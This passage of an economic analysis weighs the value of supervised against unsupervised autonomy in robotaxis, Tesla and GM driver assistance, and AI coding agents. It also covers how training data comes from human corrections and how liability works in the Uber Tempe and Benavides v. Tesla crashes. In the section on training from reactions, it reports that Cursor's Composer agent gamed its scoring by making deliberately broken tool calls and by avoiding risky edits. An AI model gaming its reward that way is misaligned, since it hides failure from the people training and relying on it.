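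They expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink as well. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer of the experts it will need later. There is no sign of this yet at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the pool of reviewers grew by half, but two years is too short to test the idea.

The weakest assumption is that verification stays slow. A person reading a report is still slow, but within a year the software company had AI reviewing 84% of its pull requests. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. How serious this is depends on how many they share. Suppose 5% of an agent's outputs are faulty and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the faults it can see. If it can see them all, 0.5% of outputs go out faulty. If it can't see half of them, 2.75%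 do. A firm that relies on such a reviewer can find out which case it is in only by having people check a sample.

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), which summarizes the same work, warns of agents that satisfy visible measures such as speed or volume without proper human verification. The software company is a mild example. It officially measured success by the number of accepted pull requests, which showed the doubling of output but not the thinner human review.

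### Where checking goes when people stop watching

Cutting supervision doesn't save all the time people used to spend on it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching each step, the work of verification moves elsewhere. Before the agent starts, someone has to decide what it may touch. While it runs, software has to keep records and stop it at the right moments. Afterwards, someone has to judge the result, repair any damage and deal with complaints. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox because an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but also more dependent on whatever replaces the watching.

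They examined 63 public documents about agents to see how much of this machinery is visible from outside. Forty-six were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| What the document clearly describes | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent gets access to tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent does | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop it | 6 |
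| Whether the checker is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and a company may have controls it doesn't describe in public. The counts show only what an outsider can find out. They don't measure the amount of checking or anyone's hours, so the claim that verification moves instead of disappearing rests more on argument than on data.

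Even if the claim is right, moving the work can greatly reduce it, because a firm sets permissions and writes tests once for many tasks. If this takes 40 hours and the agent then does 1,000 similar tasks, it adds 2.4 minutes to each, compared with the 20 minutes of briefing and checking in the earlier example of an hour-long task. The saving is much smaller when every task is different, because the firm has to set up new checks for each one.

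Some of the work also moves to people the firm doesn't pay. If an AI booking agent cancels the wrong passenger's trip, the passenger has to notice, find out who is responsible and get it fixed. The firm's accounts will show less time spent on checking but won't include the passenger's time, just as a robotaxi company's accounts leave out the time of the police officer who moves a stuck car.

### Checking later, in batches or by machine

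GPT-5 did seven hours of expert work in under five minutes. Reviewing the result took 24 times as long as that, but still only about a quarter of the time the expert would have needed to do the task. A safety driver has to watch for the whole trip, but the time needed to supervise an agent depends on how quickly a person can judge the result, and reading a report is usually quicker than writing one.

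Because the result can wait, one person can also keep several agents busy. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and more and more of them were running at least four agents at once. The 3.1 figure isn't quite a supervision ratio, since the researchers also did their own work and some of the agents' hours were unproductive.

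Waiting also lets the supervisor check similar results together. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to learn a set of accounts and 8 minutes to check each report based on them. Checking ten reports on ten separate days, and relearning the accounts each time, takes 380 minutes, but checking them in one sitting takes 110.

Tests can reject many bad results before anyone reads them. Suppose that, at GPT-5's 39% success rate, an automatic test passes every good output and rejects two-thirds of the bad ones, and the AI tries again after each rejection. About 66% of the outputs that reach the expert would then be good. The average time per task would fall from 360 minutes to about 255, even though the expert would still read every output that passed and the AI would be no better. This assumes the AI's attempts are independent, but in practice a model often repeats its mistakes.

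Such a test is easier to write for code than for a legal opinion or a sales plan, where another model may have to judge the output. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare outputs in GDPval, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The model was therefore almost as good a stand-in for an expert as a second expert would be, but neither is a reliable test of whether this kind of work is right.

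All these methods depend on catching the fault before it does harm. Shi and DiFranzo argue that human attention belongs just before actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment or a message to a customer, and that reading a file may need no interruption. A firm can let an agent prepare 100 payments overnight and have someone approve them together in the morning. If it wants the agent to send each payment immediately, it must either keep someone available all night or let the money go out unchecked.

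## What is partial relief worth to users?

The savings calculated so far count only hours of labor, so they leave out any benefit from making a supervisor's hours easier. A taxi company can ignore that benefit because it pays a safety driver the same for an easy shift as for a tiring one. But when the supervisor is also the customer, a firm can sell comfort. If software handles the steering and stop-and-go traffic during a commuter's daily hour in the car, the commuter gets home less tired and may gladly pay for that, even though the software hasn't replaced a worker or freed any time. Others may pay because long trips have become hard for them, or because they feel safer with the software running.

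If enough people feel this way, supervised autonomy is a good business in its own right, and Wentworth's guess that it generates less than 10% of the value of full autonomy is far too low.

### What buyers say they would pay

Daziano, Sarrias and Leard estimated the value of both kinds of automation in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay to Let Cars Drive for Them?* (2017), using an online survey of 1,260 Americans. Respondents chose between hypothetical cars that differed in price, energy efficiency and automation. Such choices let researchers put a price on a feature that nobody can buy yet. If people are as likely to choose a car with partial automation as an otherwise identical car that lacks it and costs $3,500 less, partial automation is worth about $3,500 to them.

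The average household would pay about $3,500 for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation. Partial automation therefore has 71% of the value of full automation, at least seven times the share Wentworth guessed.

Households differ widely around these averages. Demand was split about evenly between high, modest and none, and a significant share of people would pay more than $10,000 for full automation. Most of a carmaker's revenue may therefore come from the keenest buyers. Suppose three equal groups value full automation at nothing, $3,000 and $11,700, which averages $4,900. A price of $3,000 attracts two groups and brings in $2,000 per household. A price of $11,700 attracts only one group but brings in $3,900 per household. The carmaker then needs to know how much more the keenest third value full automation than partial, and that difference could be much larger or smaller than the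 average household's.

A smaller survey found a bigger gap between the value of partial and full automation. In *Assessing public opinions of and interest in new vehicle technologies*, Bansal, Kockelman and Singh (2016) asked 347 Austin residents what they would pay to add automation to their current cars. On average, they would pay $3,300 for partial automation, 45% of the $7,253 they would pay for full automation. Partial automation here meant Level 3 on the scale that US regulators then used, so the driver could sometimes stop watching the road. Driver assistance offers less relief, so its share would presumably be below 45%.

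The *2019 autonomous vehicle report* by the consultancy AlixPartners found a much smaller gap, with consumers willing to spend only 8% to 24% more for hands-off autonomy than for the Level 2 driver assistance already on sale. If those percentages are relative to the price of the driver-assistance package, that package already provides between 81% and 93% of the value of hands-off autonomy. But AlixPartners also reports that interest and willingness to pay drop significantly below Level 5, which is hard to reconcile with such a small premium.

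All three surveys are limited because hardly any of the respondents had ridden in a driverless car and none were spending real money. Wentworth's extra hour each weekday comes to about 250 hours a year, so a household that pays $4,900 for full automation would pay $1.96 an hour over a car's ten-year life. Few people would sell an hour of their free time for $2, so the respondents probably didn't believe they would get the hour, or didn't trust the car enough to use it. If so, the surveys undervalue full automation and make partial automation look too good by comparison.

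### How economists value an hour in the car

Economists measure the value of travel time by what people give up to shorten a trip. A driver who pays a $6 toll to save 20 minutes values the time at at least $18 an hour. Governments use such figures to decide whether a new road is worth building. The US Department of Transportation values an hour of local personal travel at half the median household's hourly income, or about $20 at recent incomes.

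Researchers again have to ask people about vehicles that aren't on sale. *Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences* (2019) used a web survey in which 512 Sydney residents each chose, eight times, a home and whether to commute from it by conventional car, self-driving car or public transport. If someone accepts a longer commute in the self-driving car than in the conventional one when everything else is equal, they must mind time in the self-driving car less.

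Driving takes time that the driver can't use for anything else, and it may be unpleasant. Driver assistance only makes it less unpleasant. The driver still has to watch the road, but their hands and feet get a rest and they make fewer small decisions. A driverless car also frees part of that time for other things.

Suppose an hour of driving costs a driver $12 in lost time and $8 in unpleasantness. If driver assistance removes half of the unpleasantness, it is worth $4 an hour. A driverless car might remove three-quarters of the unpleasantness, worth $6, and free up half the hour, worth another $6. Driver assistance is then worth a third as much as the driverless car. For someone who hates driving but has little else to do in the car, the unpleasantness might cost $14 and the lost time $6. On the same assumptions, driver assistance is worth $7 and the driverless car $13.50, so the share rises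 to 52%. The figures are invented, but they show why people who want to work or sleep on the way get the least from a car they must watch. A few people may find watching a machine more tiring than driving, and for them driver assistance is worth nothing.

*Assessing the effect of autonomous driving on value of travel time savings* (Kolarova, Steck and Bahamonde-Birke, 2019) used a German survey to estimate that people would pay 41% less to avoid an hour of commuting in a driverless car than an hour of commuting at the wheel. It found no significant difference for shopping and leisure trips. For a commuter who would pay $20 to avoid an hour of driving, the reduction is worth $8.20. Because the study compared ordinary driving with a car that needs no supervision, the value of supervised driving should lie somewhere between zero and that figure.

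Unfamiliarity distorts these estimates too. Gao, Ranjbari and MacKenzie (2019), in *Would being driven by others affect the value of travel time?*, found that Americans put the cost of an hour in a ride-hailing car 13% below that of driving themselves. If the car had no driver, they put it 15% above, although a passenger is just as free to read or sleep. The researchers suggest that people were not yet familiar or comfortable with the technology. The answers might well be different after millions of driverless rides.

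A cruder method uses the pay of hired drivers. *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification* (2019) takes the $12 an hour earned by American taxi and ride-share drivers as the amount customers will pay not to drive. At that rate, Wentworth's 250 hours would be worth $3,000 a year. But most commuters don't hire a driver at $12 an hour, so not driving must be worth less than that to many of them. People who do take taxis are also paying to avoid parking or owning a car.

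### What drivers pay for assistance

Sales reflect real payments rather than hypothetical ones. At $99 a month, Tesla's supervised system costs $1,188 a year. A subscriber who uses it for an hour each weekday pays about $4.75 an hour for the relief, which is 40% of the $12 estimate for not driving at all and 58% of the $8.20 estimate. The true share could be higher for subscribers, who may value the relief at more than they pay, and is presumably lower for drivers who turn the subscription down.

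Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions for the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.04 million a year earlier. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that the count includes people who bought the system outright. Tesla ended outright sales in February 2026, after charging as much as $15,000. Hundreds of thousands of these buyers bought on a promise of unsupervised driving that Tesla has yet to deliver. Part of what they paid was therefore for full autonomy, and counting that part as revenue from supervised driving overstates what supervised driving is worth.

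The monthly payments are better evidence. Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* reports that about half of the 1.74 million pay by the month, and puts Tesla's income from them at about $1.04 billion a year. That is about $260 million a quarter, or 1.3% of the car business's third-quarter revenue of $20.56 billion. The sum is more impressive next to the company's operating profit of $718 million, since software, once developed, costs little to supply to one more car. According to 苏, Tesla says that growth in subscriptions and a better mix of models and regions raised the gross margin on its cars, excluding regulatory credits, to 18.1% from 15.4% a year earlier.

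Tesla also reports that more than 75% of its new cars in North America came with a subscription, up from 55% in the previous quarter. Every new car includes a free month, and Tesla's head of AI software says people sign up anyway. But the company hasn't defined the 75% precisely, and it doesn't disclose how many subscribers cancel. A buyer who cancels after three months has shown that the relief wasn't worth $99. About one in six of the 10.2 million vehicles Tesla has delivered has the system, although some of the others are off the road or in countries that haven't approved it.

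General Motors sells Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road. GM (2025) reported more than 500,000 active Super Cruise subscribers in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, GM based its full-year outlook partly on having a million cars with the system, according to a translated transcript of its earnings call (智通财经, *通用汽车(GM.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). All of GM's software and services brought in over $800 million that quarter, or 1.6% of its $50 billion in revenue. The company describes these sales as high-margin, but they include OnStar, a connected-car service with far more subscribers than Super Cruise.

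GM's usage figures suggest that the relief is welcome but modest. Nearly 70% of customers use Super Cruise at least once a month, so nearly a third don't. Customers drive well over a million hands-free miles a day. With about a million Super Cruise cars on the road, each million miles is one mile per car, while the average American car covers roughly 30 miles a day. Unless the daily total is many times a million, owners still do most of their driving by hand.

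GM's next Super Cruise figures will be a weaker measure of demand, because buyers of its more expensive pickups will get the system whether or not they would have chosen it. In the *Q2 2026 General Motors Co Earnings Call* (2026), GM said it would make Super Cruise standard on those trucks and expected this to add 160,000 units.

In China, Tesla's competitors charge much less than Tesla for driver assistance, and some charge nothing. Tesla charges a one-time 64,000 yuan (roughly $9,000), according to 金融界's *特斯拉三季度归母净利润同比降43%，马斯克称消费者今天能买到的车里FSD无真正对手* (2026). Huawei's comparable system lists at 36,000 yuan, and a cheaper version costs about 12,000 yuan after subsidies. Xpeng includes driver assistance in its P7+ without charge, and BYD offers it in cars that sell for around 70,000 yuan, little more than the price of Tesla's software alone.

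Chinese drivers may value the relief as much as American drivers do, but competition in China passes most of that value on to drivers, and carmakers benefit mainly by selling more cars. Tesla also believes that its system increases demand for its vehicles, so subscription revenue may understate what it earns from supervised driving. Removing the supervisor would not protect a carmaker from competition either, because rivals could give away unsupervised driving too once they had it.

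### Coding assistants

Programmers have bought supervised AI on a larger scale than drivers have. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) within six months of its public release. By February 2026 it reported over $2.5 billion. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, passed $1 billion in November 2025, and Microsoft reported 4.7 million paying subscribers to GitHub Copilot in January 2026. Sales were growing fast, so current totals are probably much higher. Unlike Tesla's software, these products use costly computing power each time they run, so less of the revenue is profit.

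Programmers also seem to value the relief itself. Many turned down METR's second trial rather than do half their work without AI, even though the measured speedups were small. An employer cares mainly about output, but a programmer may prefer checking code to typing it even when checking takes just as long.

A supervised product can sell very well, but it is hard to estimate from these sales how much more an unsupervised one would earn, partly because some of the revenue already comes from experienced users who don't approve each step. The bigger difficulty is that an agent's price may have little to do with the time it saves, and that the need for review limits how much work a firm can give it.

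Suppose an agent can do a job that would take a programmer ten hours, and checking the result takes three. At $100 an hour, and ignoring the cost of the AI, the supervised agent saves the employer $700, while an equally reliable agent that needed no supervision would save $1,000. If competition among suppliers keeps the price at $50 per job in both cases, the employer gets all of the extra $300 from removing the supervisor.

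Removing the need for checking could also raise the supplier's revenue. A team of ten programmers who each spend 30 hours a week on checking can handle 100 such jobs a week, however many agents the team could afford to run. If the jobs needed no checking, the team might order 1,000 a week and pay the supplier ten times as much.

The supervised product's share of the full value depends on what the extra 900 jobs are worth.

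| What the firm does without checking | Weekly value, supervised | Weekly value, unsupervised | Supervised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the same 100 jobs | $70,000 | $100,000 | 70% |
| Orders 900 more, worth $100 each | $70,000 | $190,000 | 37% |
| Orders 900 more, worth $1,000 each | $70,000 | $1,000,000 | 7% |

Wentworth's guess of less than 10% is right in the last case, where the firm has almost unlimited valuable work to do. Few firms are in that position, because they do their most valuable projects first. A company that maintains one accounting program will run out of useful changes long before it makes 1,000 a week, but a company that searches for new drugs or trains AI models may not.

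Even when the amount of work is fixed, the share of the value that a supervised agent captures depends on how good the agent is. In the GDPval arithmetic, full review left only 11% of GPT-5's possible time savings, but it would leave 53% for a model whose work was good enough 80% of the time and 73% for a flawless one. Supervised agents therefore captured little of the value in 2025 but probably capture half or more of it today on tasks they usually get right, unless a shortage of reviewers is holding back a large amount of worthwhile work.

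### Why private cars differ from taxis

For a car owner's own trips, driver assistance is probably worth 40% to 60% as much as a driverless car. The Austin survey and the comparison of Tesla's price with the value of travel time both support that range. The 71% from Daziano and colleagues is probably too high, because their respondents seem to have undervalued full automation. None of these estimates is precise, but a share below 10% would be hard to explain when so many people pay $99 a month for driver assistance they still have to supervise.

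The range leaves out the value of a driverless car to people who can't supervise one. Such a car could take a child to school, bring home someone who has been drinking, or let a blind person own a car they can use alone. The range also leaves out the money a car could earn while its owner is at work. Tesla plans to let customers add their cars to its robotaxi network. If these uses doubled the value of a driverless car, driver assistance's share of that value would fall to between 20% and 30%.

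A taxi company with safety drivers gets none of the value, even if it uses the same software as the private car, because it pays for the supervision while the safety driver gets the comfort. The company could benefit only if drivers accepted lower pay for the easier job. If they took 5% less than $25 an hour, the company would save about 8 cents a mile at 15 miles an hour, less than a third of the estimated 27 cents a mile for the self-driving equipment.

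Tesla may soon test directly how much private drivers would pay to stop watching the road. According to Stumpf, it plans to offer unsupervised driving to owners by the summer of 2027, in approved areas and only on its newest hardware. Tesla has missed such dates before. But if it sells both versions side by side, the difference in price will be better evidence than surveys. If owners who now pay $99 a month for supervised driving would pay $300 for the unsupervised version, supervised driving would be earning about a third of what full autonomy could earn from them.

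## Does the supervised phase pay for itself in data?

Tesla collects data as well as fees from the customers who supervise its software. When a driver takes over, the company can find out where the software was about to go wrong, or at least where the driver thought it was. Supervised autonomy may therefore be worth running even at a loss, because the firm can use these corrections to improve the system and make its money later, when the system no longer needs supervision. Drug companies similarly fund trials before a drug earns anything.

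### How a correction becomes training data

When a safety driver takes over, the car's log of the last few seconds shows a situation that the software may not be able to handle. Engineers search the fleet's other logs for similar scenes and label what is in them, such as a road worker holding a stop sign. They can also rebuild the scene in a simulator and vary it by moving the worker or changing the lighting, so one intervention can yield thousands of practice cases. After retraining the software, they test it on old scenes as well as new ones, because fixing one fault can cause another.

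Waymo (2023) says its cars take days to cover tens of thousands of miles, while its simulator takes minutes. The training loop described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines a driving AI, a simulator, and a "critic" that looks for weaknesses in the driving. Such a critic can also find faults in trips that nobody supervised, so human corrections are only one source of training data.

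Coding products get a reaction almost every time someone uses them. The code editor Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained Tab on these reactions using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well.

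In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it scores an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore gets the highest score by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If Tab used to make 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, it now makes 79 and they still accept about 30, so rejections fall from 70 to about 49.

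Cursor has since used the same approach on Composer, which, unlike Tab, is a coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into scores, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the next version. In a trial on live users, the retrained agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains are small, but Cursor doesn't pay the users who supply the corrections and can repeat the cycle several times a day. GitHub also uses reinforcement learning and frequent updates to improve Copilot's edit suggestions.

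Training on people's reactions teaches a model to get good reactions, which isn't quite the same as doing good work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its Composer model called a software tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the scoring.

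Faults that users miss are harder to correct. If programmers catch only half of an agent's faulty edits, the other half may count as successes in training. Experienced users often let agents run without approving each step, so some apparent approval comes from people who haven't checked the work. Longer tasks also produce fewer reactions. Composer's users mostly respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between responses. They think this feedback will be clearer because the user will be judging a finished result.

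### Who pays for the supervision

Tesla gets its supervised driving data from customers who pay to use the system, rather than from paid safety drivers. These customers were driving about 29 million supervised miles a day by late April 2026 and passed 10 billion in total soon afterwards, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). At $25 an hour and an average of 30 miles an hour, hiring safety drivers to cover those miles would cost $24 million a day, or nearly $9 billion a year. Tesla could hardly afford to buy data on this scale, since its entire research and development spending is about $11 billion a year.

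A correction from a car's owner may be less useful as data than one from a safety driver. A company can train safety drivers to report why they took over, while an owner may take over out of impatience or to catch an exit, leaving engineers to guess why.

Waymo pays specialists to sit behind the wheel when it enters a new city. In Phoenix, where it first offered driverless rides, the supervised phase took years. Its program for early riders began there in 2017, and its driverless public service began in 2020 (Waymo, 2022).

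Waymo seems to have moved faster in recent cities. A news photograph shows one of its cars in San Diego on 16 January 2026, and on 8 July the specialists were about to leave the cars, according to Aere (2026) in *Driverless rideshare company Waymo to soon begin autonomous rides in San Diego*. People were therefore behind the wheel there for at least 24 weeks, and possibly much longer, since testing may have started before the photograph. Employees were to ride first. Waymo welcomed its first public riders in San Diego, Denver and Tampa on 1 September, about eight weeks after the July announcement. That announcement also included Las Vegas, which wasn't among the cities that opened to the public on 1 September.

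Engineering doesn't always determine how quickly a driverless service expands. Waymo received final approval to start service in San Diego only in August, according to *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026). *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported that Detroit reached driverless testing in October. Waymo plans to welcome its first riders in Toronto in 2028, according to CleanTechnica. The company also brings specialists back when it changes the vehicle, as it did in July for the Hyundai Ioniq 5.

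The wages for one city are modest. Suppose Waymo runs 50 cars for 180 days, each with a specialist on board for 16 hours a day. At $25 an hour, the wages total $3.6 million. By the earlier estimate, a driverless taxi costs about $1.33 a mile less to run than an ordinary one, even after paying for remote assistance. If Waymo then runs 200 driverless taxis in the city, each driving 200 miles a day, it recovers the wages in 68 days. Prentzel (2026) reports in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* that the company has 20 more cities planned. The calculation leaves out the years of engineering behind the system, but it shows why Waymo can afford a supervised phase in each city.

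### How many miles would prove a car safe

Before the specialists leave, the company has to decide whether the car is safe enough without them. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, calculated how far a self-driving car would have to travel to prove it was safe enough.

The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car had the same rate, r, its chance of driving m miles without a death would be e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the car's rate is lower, a company has to drive far enough without a death to bring this chance down to 5%. That happens when rm = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so the required distance is 3/r, or about 275 million miles.

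A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover the required 275 million miles. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 580 million. Even a car that was 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. It would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving that it was safer at all. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

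Waymo's cars now drive 275 million miles in about 16 months only because the company has already removed the drivers. Its safety evidence comes mostly from crashes that are more common than deaths. Waymo reports that over 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, or 47 fewer. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50, a gap far too large to be luck.

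The result for a single city can be much weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no such crash in 5.4 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 1.2. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same record. The 50 supervised cars in the example above would drive only about 2.2 million miles in 180 days at 15 miles an hour, so their record would be even weaker evidence about serious crashes.

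A company therefore has to remove its first drivers before crash statistics can settle the question. Waymo (2025) describes combining crash data with a safety framework and a safety case, a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

### What a supervised mile can't show

Tesla's customers drive 275 million supervised miles in less than ten days, so Tesla has plenty of mileage. But a supervised mile tests the software and the driver together. If the driver brakes for a cyclist, nobody finds out whether the software would have braked a moment later or hit the cyclist.

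Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with its system in use, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Tesla's figure doesn't measure how many collisions the supervising drivers prevented. Suppose the software caused all of the reported collisions. If drivers prevented nine out of every ten major collisions the software would have caused, the software alone would have one about every 530,000 miles, which is worse than the average driver. If they prevented 99 out of 100, it would have one every 53,000 miles.

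When a supervising driver takes over from the software, engineers can simulate what would have happened otherwise, but the result depends on how they expect other road users, such as a cyclist, to behave. They can't count each takeover as a crash avoided, because cautious drivers often take over when the software would have driven safely without them.

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Koopman finds further problems in a report that Tesla published in November 2025. Owners probably use the system more on easy roads and in good conditions. Tesla counts a crash only if the system was active in the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule covers 30 seconds, and Tesla's report doesn't give a separate figure for deaths. The report also compares the system with the average American car, which is more than 12 years old, so any new car would look safer. On highways,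 Tesla's figures made the system look 5.9 times as safe as the average car, but only 1.8 times as safe as a manually driven Tesla with modern safety features. Koopman concludes only that the report can't show whether the system is safe, not that the system is dangerous.

Tesla considers the comparison with its own manually driven cars the most direct and says it clearly favors the system. Tesla's *Article 39*, which supports its requests for exemptions from European rules, reports major collision rates 40% to 69% lower with the system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This avoids comparing new cars with old ones, but people were still supervising the system. At best, the comparison shows that a driver is safer with the software than without it, which is good evidence for a driver-assistance product but little evidence of how safe the software would be alone.

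Supervised driving also leaves some necessary skills largely untested. An unsupervised car has to recognize when it can't handle a situation, stop somewhere safe and call for help, whereas in a supervised car the driver takes over instead.

### When more data stops helping

In January 2026 Elon Musk estimated that Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data for safe unsupervised driving, up from the 6 billion he had suggested earlier. Tesla passed 10 billion within months. At 29 million miles a day, its customers would have driven almost 5 billion more by 22 October, when the company was promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

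Waymo removed its drivers years before Tesla, though its total of 270 million driverless miles is less than Tesla's customers cover in ten days. The totals aren't directly comparable, because Waymo also learned from supervised and simulated miles, but the amount of driving didn't decide which company went driverless first.

This is partly because Tesla already has many examples of most rare events. A situation that occurs once in 100 million miles will have come up about 100 times in 10 billion miles. Finding those examples in the logs and teaching the software the right response is harder than collecting them. Waymo's 50 supervised cars in a new city, however, would have only a 2% chance of meeting such a situation in 180 days. Waymo can use them to learn about local junctions and driving habits, but it has to learn about most rare situations from its whole fleet and from simulation.

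More driving may not fix every fault, either. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* that Tesla is building its own maps to fix errors with speed limits and parking, years after Musk called self-driving systems that depend on maps brittle. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI. Thirumalai has a rival approach to promote, but Tesla's maps lend his argument some support.

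Paid supervision also becomes a more expensive source of data as the system improves. At $1.67 a mile, a safety driver who intervenes every 1,000 miles costs $1,670 per correction. If the car needs an intervention only every 100,000 miles, each correction costs $167,000. A driverless fleet still records hard braking, near misses and requests for help, but the company no longer pays safety drivers' wages. Once the car is safe enough to drive alone, the need for data is a reason to remove the safety driver, because the company can then afford many more miles.

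### What the data is worth

The value of data can explain why a taxi company accepts losses while it still pays safety drivers. But the company wants the data so that it can remove the drivers, which supports Wentworth's view of where the profit lies. If a law required a safety driver in every taxi forever, most of the data's commercial value would disappear, because better software might reduce crashes but wouldn't reduce the hours drivers are paid for.

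Suppose a supervised taxi service loses $100 million a year for three years, and removing the drivers would then be worth $2 billion. The whole return comes from unsupervised operation, so, ignoring interest, the investment is worthwhile if the chance of removing the drivers is above 15%. If competition cuts that value to $1 billion, the chance has to be above 30%.

Unlike a taxi company with safety drivers, firms that sell supervised products to the people who supervise them can profit from their data without ever removing the supervisor. The corrections Cursor collects improve its agent, which then wastes less of programmers' time even if they still check its work. In the GDPval calculation, raising the share of usable outputs from 39% to 60% saved 85 minutes per task, even though an expert still reviewed every output. Tesla's subscribers also get a smoother ride from better software while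 they still watch the road.

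## Does keeping a human in charge save on liability?

If a person is officially in control, a court may blame that person for a crash, and the company that made the system may pay less or nothing. If the company avoids enough damages this way, it has a reason to keep a human supervisor even when the system saves that person no time.

Whether keeping a human in charge reduces a company's liability depends on who employs that person. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. A taxi company that blames its own safety driver may escape a criminal charge, but it still has to compensate the victims. A carmaker can blame the customer who was supervising the car, who isn't its employee and has their own insurance.

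### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system, with a safety driver on board, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports in its summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

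The system did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the safety driver instead. Hickert and colleagues used an estimate that people need about 5 to 8 seconds to take control of a vehicle safely, so this was far too late for anyone who wasn't already watching. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking down toward her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

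The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause but found that Uber had contributed. The company had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking and cut the number of employees supervising each car from two to one. Uber also had cameras pointed at its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. The agency described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails.

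Only Vasquez, the safety driver, faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as Meyer reported in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death* (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). But Uber still bore the financial cost, as it settled with Herzberg's family and shut down its testing in Arizona.

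Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over what it did. According to EPIC, an organization for ethnographers who work in industry, this protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. Companies may create such a zone by accident or on purpose.

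The Tempe crash only partly fits the description. Vasquez could have braked, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would have had time to. But Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, then removed most of the safeguards against lapses.

Drivers of private cars can end up in the same position. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance package, ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of a motorist who was using a partially automated system.

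### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida civil case gives the best evidence of how much liability a seller avoids when the customer supervises. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla.

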